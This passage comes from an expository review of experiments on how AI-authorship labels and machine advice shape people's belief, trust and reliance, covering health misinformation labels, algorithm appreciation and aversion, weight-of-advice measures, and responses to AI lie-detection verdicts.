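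Responses to the two mixed labels suggest that people cared about who had the ideas. Participants tended to read "human with AI assistance" as a person's ideas that AI had polished, and they treated it much like purely human writing. They tended to read "AI with human assistance" as an AI's ideas that a person had refined, and they treated it much like purely AI writing.

The large effect of the human label is harder to explain. It raised ratings of flawed comments by 0.95 points over no label, or 24% of the range, which is several times the usual effect of a label on news. Guesses about authorship do not explain this. When Gallegos and colleagues showed people an unlabeled message, more people guessed that a human had written it than guessed that an AI had. If Nahar and colleagues' unlabeled group had guessed similarly, their ratings should have fallen between those for the human and AI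 labels, but they were close to the AI ratings. The introduction to fallacies may have made everyone wary, and the human label may then have reassured people.

The experiment also tested how well people judge reasoning rather than truth. A comment can argue badly for a true conclusion or make a false claim without committing a fallacy. Half of the comments were flawed, which is probably more than people meet in ordinary reading. However, the main result held among the 415 participants who correctly recalled which label they had seen, so it does not depend on people who missed the label.

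### An AI label that made false posts more believable

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that an AI label on health information had a harmful effect. Between March and May 2024, 433 people in China read eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the Chinese social media platform Weibo. GPT-4 wrote the posts from articles on an official website that debunks scientific rumors. Four gave the correct information and four repeated the rumors as if they were true.

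The survey software randomly decided whether to label each post, so most participants would have seen both labeled and unlabeled posts. The label appeared in red above the text and read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI." Participants knew that some posts were incorrect, and they rated the credibility of each post from 1 to 5.

Lin and Zhang had expected the label to lower belief in false posts and raise belief in correct ones. The opposite happened. They report the result as regression coefficients, from which one can work out how the four kinds of post compared. Take labeled correct posts as the starting point, with a value of 0. Correct posts without a label scored 0.209 higher, and false posts with a label scored 0.087 higher. For false posts without a label, the model adds both of these coefficients and an interaction term of −0.922:

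0.209 + 0.087 − 0.922 = −0.626

| Post | Without label | With AI label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False | −0.63 | 0.09 | +0.71 |
| Gap between correct and false | 0.84 | −0.09 | |

People found correct posts clearly more credible than false ones when the posts had no labels, but found the false ones at least as credible when the posts were labelled. In signal-detection terms, discrimination fell to about zero, and the criterion moved towards belief because the false posts gained more credibility than the correct ones lost. This does not match any of the three patterns in the first table, which are all based on the assumption that a label can only create doubt.

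A separate analysis by topic is consistent with these figures. For people with average attitudes towards AI, the label lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.31 points for food safety and 0.10 for disease prevention, an average of 0.21. It raised the credibility of false posts about food safety by 1.05 points. The overall increase for false posts was 0.71, so if both topics counted equally, the increase for false posts about disease prevention was about 0.4. Much of the effect on false posts therefore came from the two about food safety.

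The label raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.42 points among people with relatively few negative views of AI and by 0.69 points among people with relatively many. People with more negative views also marked down correct food posts more heavily.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the label brought the machine heuristic to mind, making false claims seem objective, while correct posts lost the authority of a human expert. This would require the label to help false posts and hurt correct ones. A simpler explanation is that people who saw the label judged the source and paid less attention to the text. If they gave every labeled post roughly the rating they thought AI content deserved, ratings would rise for false posts and fall for correct ones, and the two would end up similar, as they did.

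This result calls for caution, partly because people's opinions of the posts may have been less stable than the pretest suggested. Lin and Zhang chose correct posts that scored above 3.5 in the pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so the two kinds should have been at least a point apart. In the main experiment, the gap was only 0.84 even without labels. The result held when the analysis allowed for differences between individual posts, but eight posts are too few to show much about how other posts would fare.

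### Why the results conflict

Lin and Zhang think culture may explain why their results differ from Western ones, because people in China tend to have more favorable attitudes towards AI. Another Chinese experiment makes this explanation less likely. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* (Li and Yang, 2024) used the same recruitment platform in April 2024, also with health information, and found almost no effect.

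The 800 participants each read one accurate and one inaccurate news item, and one accurate and one inaccurate advertisement. Half saw a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI" at the lower left of every text, and the other half saw no labels. The accurate texts were real news and advertising, and ChatGPT wrote the inaccurate ones.

| Text | Accuracy rating without label (1–7) | Accuracy rating with AI label (1–7) |
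|---|---|---|
| Accurate news | 5.68 | 5.67 |
| Accurate advertisement | 4.98 | 4.94 |
| Inaccurate news | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Inaccurate advertisement | 3.70 | 3.72 |

None of the differences exceeds 0.04 points. With 400 people in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference for one text by about 0.1 points. An increase as large as the one Lin and Zhang found for false posts would have been more than a full point on this scale, so Li and Yang would almost certainly have detected it. The label did slightly increase people's willingness to share inaccurate texts relative to accurate ones, which weakly resembles Lin and Zhang's result. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Li and Yang recruited the whole labeled group before they began recruiting the unlabeled one.

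This table compares the three experiments. The last two rows give the change in ratings from no label to an AI label, as a share of the scale's range.

| | Nahar and colleagues | Lin and Zhang | Li and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 505 in the United States | 433 in China | 800 in China |
| Date | January 2026 | March–May 2024 | April 2024 |
| Texts | 32 comments, half with fallacies | 8 health posts, half false | 4 health texts, half inaccurate |
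| Labels each person saw | One label throughout, or none | Assigned at random to each post | On every text, or none |
| Label | Plain statement of authorship | Red notice above the text | Yellow warning sign below the text |
| Sound or accurate texts | −2% | −5% | −0.4% |
| Flawed or false texts | +3% | +18% | +0.2% |

The differences are in the same direction in all three sets of figures, but only Lin and Zhang's are statistically significant. People were no better at catching false statements with an AI label than without one in any of these experiments.

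The kind of text explains part of the conflict. A fallacy can be found in the comment itself, so how closely people read affects whether they catch it. A false claim about which foods cause cancer may contain no such clue, and a reader who doesn't already know the answer gains little from reading it twice. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), participants who were told nothing about the text's source did not rate true text significantly differently from text containing hallucinated facts. The paper suggests that they may have judged how professional the writing sounded. Readers who do this can barely tell true text from false, so there is almost no ability for a label to improve.

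Lin and Zhang mixed labeled and unlabeled posts, which may also have drawn attention to the label. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, unlabeled items gain credibility when only some items carry a warning, even after people learn how the labels work. This could help explain why correct posts seemed less credible with a label than without one. But the same effect should have made false posts seem less credible with a label too, and they seemed more credible.

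The wording makes the results harder to explain. A red notice that begins with "Attention" sounds more like a warning than Li and Yang's label does, so one would expect it to reduce belief. Perhaps some readers took "detected" to mean that somebody had checked the post and found no problem other than AI authorship, but neither experiment tested this.

The result closest to Lin and Zhang's comes from the Polish experiment by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, in which the ChatGPT format made only false health texts more believable, but that experiment changed the layout as well as the label. Nobody has explained why a label alone made false health posts much more believable in one Chinese experiment and had no effect in another. Lin and Zhang's result suggests that a label can backfire, but someone would need to repeat their experiment with many more posts to show whether labels usually do.

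### More evidence before any answer

Unlike ratings, which record only the final judgment, response times can show how people reached it, including whether they became more careful without changing their answers. Psychologists study this process with evidence-accumulation models, which assume that evidence for each possible answer builds up as a person looks at the material, and that the person chooses the first answer with enough evidence.

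Three quantities determine the result. The accumulation rate, or drift, is how fast evidence for an answer builds up, and it is higher when the material clearly supports that answer. The starting point is how much of a head start an answer has before the person sees any evidence. The decision threshold is how much evidence the person requires before answering. In a simplified version of the model:

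response time = (decision threshold − starting point) / accumulation rate + time for seeing the material and pressing the button

The model can separate three reasons for treating AI advice differently. If people found AI advice less convincing, evidence in its favor would build up more slowly. If they were inclined to reject it from the outset, "disagree" would have a larger head start. If they were more careful, the decision threshold would be higher, so they would need more evidence for both answers and neither would be favored. The head start is similar to the criterion because it makes one answer more likely.

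Someone with a high decision threshold takes longer to say either yes or no. This differs from Levine's suspicion threshold, which is high in trusting people.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, applied such a model to medical advice. In each of two experiments, they analyzed the answers of 46 people whom they had recruited online, not in a clinic. Participants looked at X-rays of arms, hands, legs and feet, half of which showed a broken bone. Above each image was a piece of advice, such as "AI: Fractured", and participants pressed a key to agree or disagree. In one block of 196 images the advice supposedly came from an AI, and in another it came from humans. The humans were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The advice was right about 65% of the time in the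 first experiment and 60% in the second.

People took longer to respond to AI advice than to human advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the model, the delay was explained by a higher decision threshold, and there was no difference between human and AI advice in how fast evidence built up. People were biased towards agreeing with advice from the start, and this bias was no smaller when the advice came from an AI.

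The estimates roughly match the measured delays. When people agreed with correct advice in the first experiment, the distance from the starting point to the threshold was 3.51 for human advice and 3.90 for AI advice, and evidence built up at 4.01 per second. The extra 0.39 would take about 0.10 seconds to cover, close to the 0.09 seconds that van Maanen and colleagues measured across all answers. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 0.04 seconds, compared with a measured delay of 0.047.

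In the first experiment, participants agreed with 82% of correct advice and 26% of incorrect advice, and the supposed source made no significant difference, so slower answers did not mean disbelief. These shares correspond to a d' of about 1.6, which means participants were far better at recognizing bad advice than people usually are at recognizing lies. They could see the X-ray, and van Maanen and colleagues had chosen fractures that were easy to see.

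A higher threshold normally makes answers more accurate, because misleading evidence is less likely to reach it first, but it brought no visible benefit in these experiments. The only significant difference in agreement came in the second experiment, when the image showed no fracture and the advice correctly said so. Participants then agreed with 92% of the radiologists' advice and 88% of the AI's, so they rejected slightly more correct advice when it came from an AI.

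The evidence for a higher threshold for AI advice is fairly strong in the first experiment and weaker in the second. In the first, the probability that the threshold was higher ranged from 82% to 99%, depending on the answer and on whether the advice was right. In the second, it ranged from 70% to 83% in three cases but was only 31% when people rejected correct advice. The difference between sources was also small. The head start towards agreeing was 5 to 30 times as large, so a general readiness to accept advice mattered much more than who gave it.

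Neither experiment included advice without a named source, so the difference in response times can't show whether the AI label made people more careful or the human label made them less careful, as it seems to have done in the experiment on fallacies. People judged more quickly in both experiments when the source was human, but those who took longer also caught more errors only in the fallacy experiment.

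### Paying for a fact-check

Someone who is unsure about a statement can also look for more information, which usually takes time or money. Buchanan and Hickman (2023), in *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, registered an experiment that let people pay for certainty. They ran it in the summer of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had become widely known, and published the results in 2024 as *Do people trust humans more than ChatGPT?*

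Participants read a paragraph by either a human or ChatGPT and chose whether to trust it, distrust it or have it fact-checked. Some saw a notice such as "The following paragraph was written by a human." Others weren't told who wrote it and had to guess. The researchers planned to show the human notice to 150 people and the AI notice to another 150, with about 75 people reading each kind of paragraph without a notice.

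As Joy Buchanan explains in *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023), participants earned a bonus for correctly identifying whether the paragraph contained errors. If they chose a fact-check, they received a smaller, guaranteed bonus. The best choice depended on how sure they were. Suppose, with invented amounts, that a correct judgment earns $1, a wrong one earns nothing, and a fact-check guarantees 80 cents. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that the paragraph is free of errors should trust it, because that earns 90 cents on average. A reader who puts the chance at 10% should distrust it, which also earns 90 cents on average. Anyone who puts it between 20% and 80% should choose the fact-check.

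Buying a fact-check is therefore a sign that readers are uncertain about a statement, not that they disbelieve it. It resembles a higher decision threshold in that readers want more evidence before answering.

*Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2024) reports that participants who were told whether a human or ChatGPT wrote a paragraph bought more fact-checks than those who were not told. But they did not trust human authors more than ChatGPT. The notice also made them less likely to trust their own judgment of whether the paragraph was accurate. Buchanan suggests that being told a human had written a paragraph may have seemed suspicious.

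Authorship seemed to matter only among participants who had to guess it. They trusted paragraphs more when they thought a human had written them. This may not reflect a preference for human authors, because someone who noticed a doubtful fact might have guessed ChatGPT for that reason.

The experiment does not show whether the notices made people better at finding errors themselves, because those who bought a fact-check no longer had to find any. It does show that a label can prompt people to seek evidence, which may be more useful than closer reading when nothing in the text suggests that a claim is false. But outside the laboratory, a fact-check rarely comes with a guaranteed bonus, so many readers may not bother.

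The results for human labels are hard to reconcile. In Buchanan and Hickman's experiment, readers were as wary of text labeled as human-written as of text labeled as AI-written, and warier than readers who saw no label. In the fallacy experiment, the human label made readers less critical than no label did. Timing may partly explain the difference. In 2023, a notice that a human had written something was unusual, and readers may have wondered why it was there. By 2026, so much online text came from AI that readers may have taken the same notice as a recommendation. But the tasks also differed. Buchanan and Hickman's participants could pay to check facts, while those in the fallacy experiment only rated arguments. An experiment that used both tasks with the same labels could show which difference mattered.

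## Advice and errors: when people stop relying on a machine

Someone who has used a chatbot for months has probably noticed it make a mistake, and may remember that mistake when reading its next answer. Most label experiments don't test this, because participants read each text once and never learn whether it was true. Psychologists who study advice have looked at how much people rely on a machine before they know its record and after they see it make errors.

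### Measuring how far advice moves people

In a typical experiment, participants estimate a number, receive advice and then give a final estimate. Researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moves towards the advice as a share of the whole distance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reader guesses that Lake Baikal is 1,000 meters deep, sees an AI's answer of 1,600 meters, and changes the guess to 1,240. The reader has moved 240 of the 600 meters toward the AI's answer, so the weight of advice is 40%. It would be 0% if the reader had kept the first guess and 100% if they had adopted the AI's answer.

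People give little weight to human advice too, so a weight of 40% isn't necessarily a sign of distrust. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people usually move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although they would generally be more accurate if they moved 50%. People who believe most of what they hear can apparently still be stubborn once they have given their own answer. A low weight for a machine's advice is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers compare it with the weight people give the same advice from a person.

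### The same advice from an algorithm and from people

Logg and colleagues made this comparison in several experiments. In the first, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. This figure was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. They did the same with forecasts of song rankings and of how much one stranger would like another.

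| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Forecasting positions on the Billboard song chart | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than when it seems to come from a person. In the attraction task, 119 researchers wrongly predicted that participants would give more weight to the human advice.

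The machine heuristic could explain the preference, because the word "algorithm" suggests calculation. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define the word, and 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. A chatbot that writes in sentences may not suggest calculation as readily. The human advisers were mostly ordinary participants in earlier studies, so the experiments show that people preferred an algorithm to a layperson, not to an expert.

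Even people who preferred the algorithm gave it less weight than they should have. In another experiment, some participants received one randomly chosen person's guess, and others received advice from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's guesses. The best weights would have been about 50% for the single person and 100% for the algorithm. Participants gave the single person 24% and the algorithm 34%.

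People preferred an algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between an algorithm and themselves. Professional experience also made people less receptive to advice. A group of 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had listened to it.

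### After people see the errors

None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people respond after seeing one err. In the first of their five experiments, 361 participants acted as university admissions officers. They used information from real applications, such as test scores and work experience, to predict each applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates in a business degree. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

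Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answer after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the correct answers. A third made its own forecasts and saw the model's, and the last group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer earned $1.

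The model was the better choice for every group. It missed by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for the participants. But participants who had seen its forecasts chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a person who is no more accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

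The effect also appeared when participants' own ability was not at stake. In another experiment, 354 participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier, and those who had seen the model's forecasts were again less likely to choose it. In two more experiments, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which the model had a much larger advantage. Its average error was about half that of the participants, but seeing it perform still made people less likely to choose it.

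Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human. In three of the four experiments that allow the comparison, even the people who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

Participants' expectations help explain why. After the first experiment, they estimated how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the right answer. The actual rates in the last row are calculated from the average bonus each method would have earned, which was $1.78 for the model and $1.38 for the participants, out of a possible $10.

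| What participants had seen | Expected success rate of the model | Expected success rate of their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual success rate | 18% | 14% |

Everyone overestimated how well both forecasters would do. People who had seen the model's errors judged its accuracy better than people who had not, so losing some confidence in it was reasonable. Their mistake was switching to a forecaster that was even worse. People who saw both sets of forecasts still expected the model to succeed slightly more often than the other forecaster, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

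A belief that only a human could get an answer exactly right does not seem to explain why people preferred human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in the larger airline experiment, which had 1,036 participants. Most thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Within that group, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

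A more plausible reason is that people expect humans to improve. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. People may also want some control over the result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### Why the two results are compatible

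Logg and colleagues measured people's initial trust in algorithms, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured how much of that trust remained after people saw an algorithm's record. Logg's participants favored algorithms, and Dietvorst's avoided them after seeing the model perform. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen it perform either preferred it to human judgment or had no clear preference, so their choices do not contradict Logg's results. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers often cite Dietvorst's 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which the paper does not claim.

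*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) reports two experiments on financial advice. In the first, 189 people initially favored an algorithmic adviser over a human one. In the second, 294 people received advice over three rounds, and a single piece of inaccurate advice substantially reduced trust. An explanation after the error restored trust and may have raised it above its original level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

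A label experiment that never reveals which statements were false therefore measures only how much participants trusted AI at the start. Its results may not apply to a reader who has just found a made-up reference in a chatbot's answer.

### Whether an error acts as a trigger

An error that a user notices resembles one of Levine's five triggers, content that conflicts with what the listener already knows. It gives the user a reason to doubt that statement, but it affects reliance only if it also makes the user doubt later statements.

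If the error acts as a trigger, the user will start checking the chatbot's answers and gradually go back to accepting them if the next few are right. The recovery in Han and Ko's experiment looks similar, but it followed an explanation, which may have restored trust by persuading people that the problem was limited.

The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues are weak evidence for a trigger. Participants saw 15 forecasts in the first experiment and 10 in the airline ones, most of them at least somewhat wrong, so they could estimate the model's accuracy. They also knew they were predicting uncertain outcomes, and had probably been thinking about errors from the start. They seem to have learned that the model was worse than they had hoped, which does not require a truth-default. To test for a trigger, a researcher could have a chatbot make one obvious mistake in an ordinary conversation and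 see whether people start checking its later answers unprompted.

There is better evidence that people lose more confidence in a machine than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. In Dietvorst's first experiment, participants who saw the forecasts lowered the success rate they expected about twice as much for the model as for themselves. In the experiment with a stranger's forecasts, the expected rate fell by about 15 percentage points for the model and 8 for the stranger. The model's errors were smaller, so their size cannot explain the difference.

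Trust in the model may have fallen more partly because people had expected more of it. Han and Ko suggest another reason, that people blame a person's error on the circumstances but take an AI's error as a sign of a basic flaw. That inference makes sense for a fixed formula, which will repeat its mistake whenever it receives the same information. It is less reliable for a chatbot, which may answer the same question correctly the next time. Han and Ko's experiment on errors varied the accuracy of the advice and the explanations but did not compare an AI's error with a human's, so it does not show whether they are right.

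People do not always stop relying on a machine after it makes a mistake. Logg and colleagues cite research by Jaap Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a human. They still preferred the computer after seeing it make a mistake.

### When people prefer AI

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans when they think the AI is more capable at the task and don't think the decision needs to take account of them as individuals. People favored AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and otherwise favored humans by 0.50.

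If ratings follow a bell curve, a preference of 0.27 means that the AI's average rating is higher than about 61% of the ratings of humans. At −0.50, it is higher than only about 31%. Aversion was therefore the stronger reaction, although many of the results in the meta-analysis concern services and decisions rather than belief in statements.

People may prefer a human to a more capable AI when they want personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to an AI that is better at recognizing skin cancer, because they think medical decisions require an understanding of their particular circumstances. Plain facts, such as the depth of a lake, are the same for everyone, so whether people believe an AI's statement of them should depend mainly on whether they think the AI knows more than a human would. An error makes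 the AI seem less capable and could turn appreciation into aversion even if the task stays the same.

People also preferred AI more strongly when different people judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. The label experiments on news may show a similar pattern, since the penalty was larger when each reader saw both kinds of label.

#### Ethical advice

People seem likely to resist a machine's advice on ethical dilemmas, because the dilemmas are personal and most people doubt that a machine can understand them. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 write its own answers after showing it one example of Appiah's style. In a preliminary study that hid the sources, people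 chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time.

For the main experiment, 642 people considered five dilemmas each.

| What participants saw | Preferred the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

The labels caused the gap of about seven percentage points between the last two rows, since the advice was the same. The 19-point drop between the first two rows is harder to interpret. Reading the advice may have changed people's minds, but the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful.

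Seeing the machine's work apparently helped GPT-4 here, whereas it hurt the model in Dietvorst's experiments. This is probably because ethical advice comes with no correct answer that would expose an error. Readers could judge only how sensible the advice sounded, and GPT-4 wrote well. The same would be true of a chatbot's answer to a factual question that the reader couldn't check.

#### Sports forecasts

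People can also rely on an AI more than they admit. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning football, handball and field hockey matches at the 2024 Olympics. Many of the participants were active in the sport concerned. For some matches, they first saw an estimate attributed to an AI or a human expert. The researchers had invented these estimates and made them slightly too high or too low.

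Participants rated a team's chances an average of 4.75 percentage points higher after seeing a high estimate than after seeing a low one. The effect was about 5.4 points with the AI label and 4.1 with the expert label, a difference that could easily be random variation. The high and low estimates were roughly 15 points apart, so participants' answers shifted by about a third of that gap, much as they do with ordinary advice. Participants were slightly more confident in their answers after seeing an AI's estimate.

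Afterwards, 29% of participants said the expert's estimates had helped them most, 17% said the AI's had, and 51% said neither had helped. Even those who said neither had helped moved their forecasts towards the estimates. Participants would have seemed averse to AI from their answers about helpfulness alone, but their forecasts showed no aversion. Their forecasts had no personal consequences, and they could not see any errors because they finished before the Games began.

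#### Spotting machine-written news

In *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) studied a task that people do poorly and might expect an AI to do well. Students in Japan read fake news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated how much of each article a human had written. They then received an estimate from GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own.

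The students gave more weight to ChatGPT's advice than to their peers' advice. ChatGPT's advice was also more accurate and helped them improve more. In an additional experiment, students relied more on linguists than on ChatGPT or other students, but less than students in the main experiment had relied on ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI writing may have changed between the two experiments.

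Fu and Hanaki also analyzed separately whether the students used the advice and, if they did, how far they moved toward it. When the advice was further from a student's first estimate, the student was more likely to use it but moved a smaller share of the way. People may therefore consider advice that conflicts with their own view without fully believing it.

Trusting the AI helped only because its advice was good. Fu and Hanaki point out that AI detectors have labeled the U.S. Constitution and passages from the Bible as machine-written. Someone who relied on such a detector would do worse than someone who ignored it.

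### When an AI accuses someone of lying

An AI's verdict that a person is lying creates a conflict between the presumption that the AI's statement is true and the presumption that the person is honest. To believe the AI, people have to give up the second presumption. In truth-default theory, the verdict is a third-party warning, one of the five triggers that can lead people to stop presuming honesty.

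In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Riccardo Loconte and colleagues showed each of 373 people ten accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, half of them true and half containing lies. An invented AI rated each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), with values near zero for uncertain verdicts. Participants then gave their own rating on the same scale. The researchers told some participants that the AI was right 54% of the time and others that it was right 89% of the time.

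| The AI's accuracy | When the AI said "lie," people moved towards "true" by | When the AI said "true," people moved towards "lie" by |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 21.8 points | 7.8 points |
| 89% | 17.0 points | 2.7 points |

People stayed closer to the more accurate AI. Whichever AI they saw, they departed further from verdicts that someone had lied than from verdicts of honesty. They also generally departed further from confident verdicts than from uncertain ones, most of all when the AI was confident that someone had lied. Loconte and colleagues had instead expected people to stay closest to the accurate AI when it was most confident.

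Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, from truth-default theory, is that people presume others are honest, and a confident accusation without reasons may not be enough to overcome that presumption. People may also hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation does harm. The second is that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies, so a very confident AI seems overconfident to them. Participants who thought they were better than the AI did depart further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34), but they made this comparison after the task, so some may have concluded that they were better because they had disagreed with it so often.

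Overconfidence and a presumption of honesty together fit the results better than either does alone. Overconfidence would make people depart from every verdict, but it doesn't explain why they resisted accusations more. A presumption of honesty explains that extra resistance, but not why people also moved confident verdicts of honesty towards "lie."

The larger departures from confident verdicts may not mean that people trusted those verdicts less. Suppose that people combine the AI's rating with an impression of their own, and always give the AI the same weight, w. Then:

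departure from the AI = (1 − w) × (own impression − AI's rating)

The AI's ratings were on average about 25 points from the middle. Given that figure, the results in the table imply that people gave the less accurate AI a weight of about 40% and the more accurate one about 60%, and that their own impressions were 12 to 18 points on the "true" side. Someone who gives the more accurate AI a weight of 60% and has an impression of +18 would end up about 9 points from a rating of −5 but about 25 points from a rating of −45, even though the weight is the same.

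This calculation is approximate because it treats everyone alike, and the actual departures did not rise quite so evenly with confidence. Participants also gave no rating before they saw the AI's, so nobody can calculate their weight of advice directly. Still, the title's claim that people "reject" confident accusations may be too strong. Participants may just not have given confident verdicts extra weight. That did no harm in this experiment, because Loconte and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random and confident verdicts were no more likely to be right.

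People lost accuracy because they gave the accurate AI too little weight overall. Loconte and colleagues measured how often a rating would correctly rank a true account above a false one. The accurate AI's ratings would do so 90% of the time, but those of people who had its help would do so only 76% of the time. Their changes reduced d' from about 1.8 to 1.0. People with the less accurate AI scored 57%, not significantly better than the 54% that AI scored alone.

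People may be more likely to accept an algorithm's accusations when they have asked for its verdict. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues in which some people could choose whether to see an algorithm's verdict and others saw it automatically. Those who chose to see it were more likely to follow its accusations. They may already have trusted the algorithm more, and people who ask a chatbot questions probably also trust it more.

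## Missing, mixed and unclear labels

People often use chatbots to write emails, reviews and posts, but most of these carry no notice about who or what wrote them. A site that uses labels may miss some of the AI-written text, and a label such as "AI-assisted" leaves readers to guess how much the AI did. A label's effect on belief therefore depends partly on the text around it.

### What readers assume when there is no label

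In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) studied how people judge the sender of an unlabeled message. They asked 647 American adults in November 2024 to each imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four, but the instructions did not mention AI.

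After reading the email, one group was told that Alex had written all of it, and another that a chatbot had. A third group was told only that either was possible, and the last group was told nothing about who wrote it. Everyone then rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity, trustworthiness, intelligence and diligence. The scores below are in standard deviations above or below the average.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
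|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote the email | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

The penalty for known AI use was far larger than any found for news, but participants were judging a person rather than a statement. Some called Alex lazy or insincere for sending a thank-you note without writing any of it. Those judgments concern effort and honesty, so they are weak evidence of whether participants would have believed a fact in the email.

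Participants who knew nothing about the email's origin judged Alex as favorably as those who knew that Alex had written it. They apparently did not consider that a chatbot might have written it. When Zhu and Molnar merely raised that possibility, a "trigger" in the terms of truth-default theory, the average impression of Alex fell by 0.30, although these participants had learned nothing definite about Alex.

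Zhu and Molnar also estimated how likely the reminded group thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. They assumed that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the other two:

impression when uncertain = p × impression if AI + (1 − p) × impression if human

Here p is the probability that the reader gives to AI authorship. With the scores in the table, p is about 19%, which may have been about right for the chance that a chatbot wrote an entire email. Zhu and Molnar consider it too low because 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, but that figure counts people rather than messages. On average, participants had used a chatbot this way on 2.25 of the 14 days, and they probably wrote other messages themselves on the same days. The ratings from the group without any information are better evidence of a blind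 spot, because they imply a probability of about zero.

The reminded group may also have suspected AI more than their ratings indicate. Zhu and Molnar point out that wrongly accusing a friend of using a chatbot could be worse than being fooled, so people may give the sender the benefit of the doubt. Loconte's participants may have resisted an AI's accusations of lying for the same reason.

Greater familiarity with AI does not seem to have made people more suspicious. Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later and got the same results with 654 new participants and different messages, including a dating profile and an apology for a canceled dinner. Molnar's article for Katie Couric Media, *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, reports that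 people who used AI at least every other day penalized known AI use slightly less than others did, but were no more likely to suspect AI use when nobody mentioned it.

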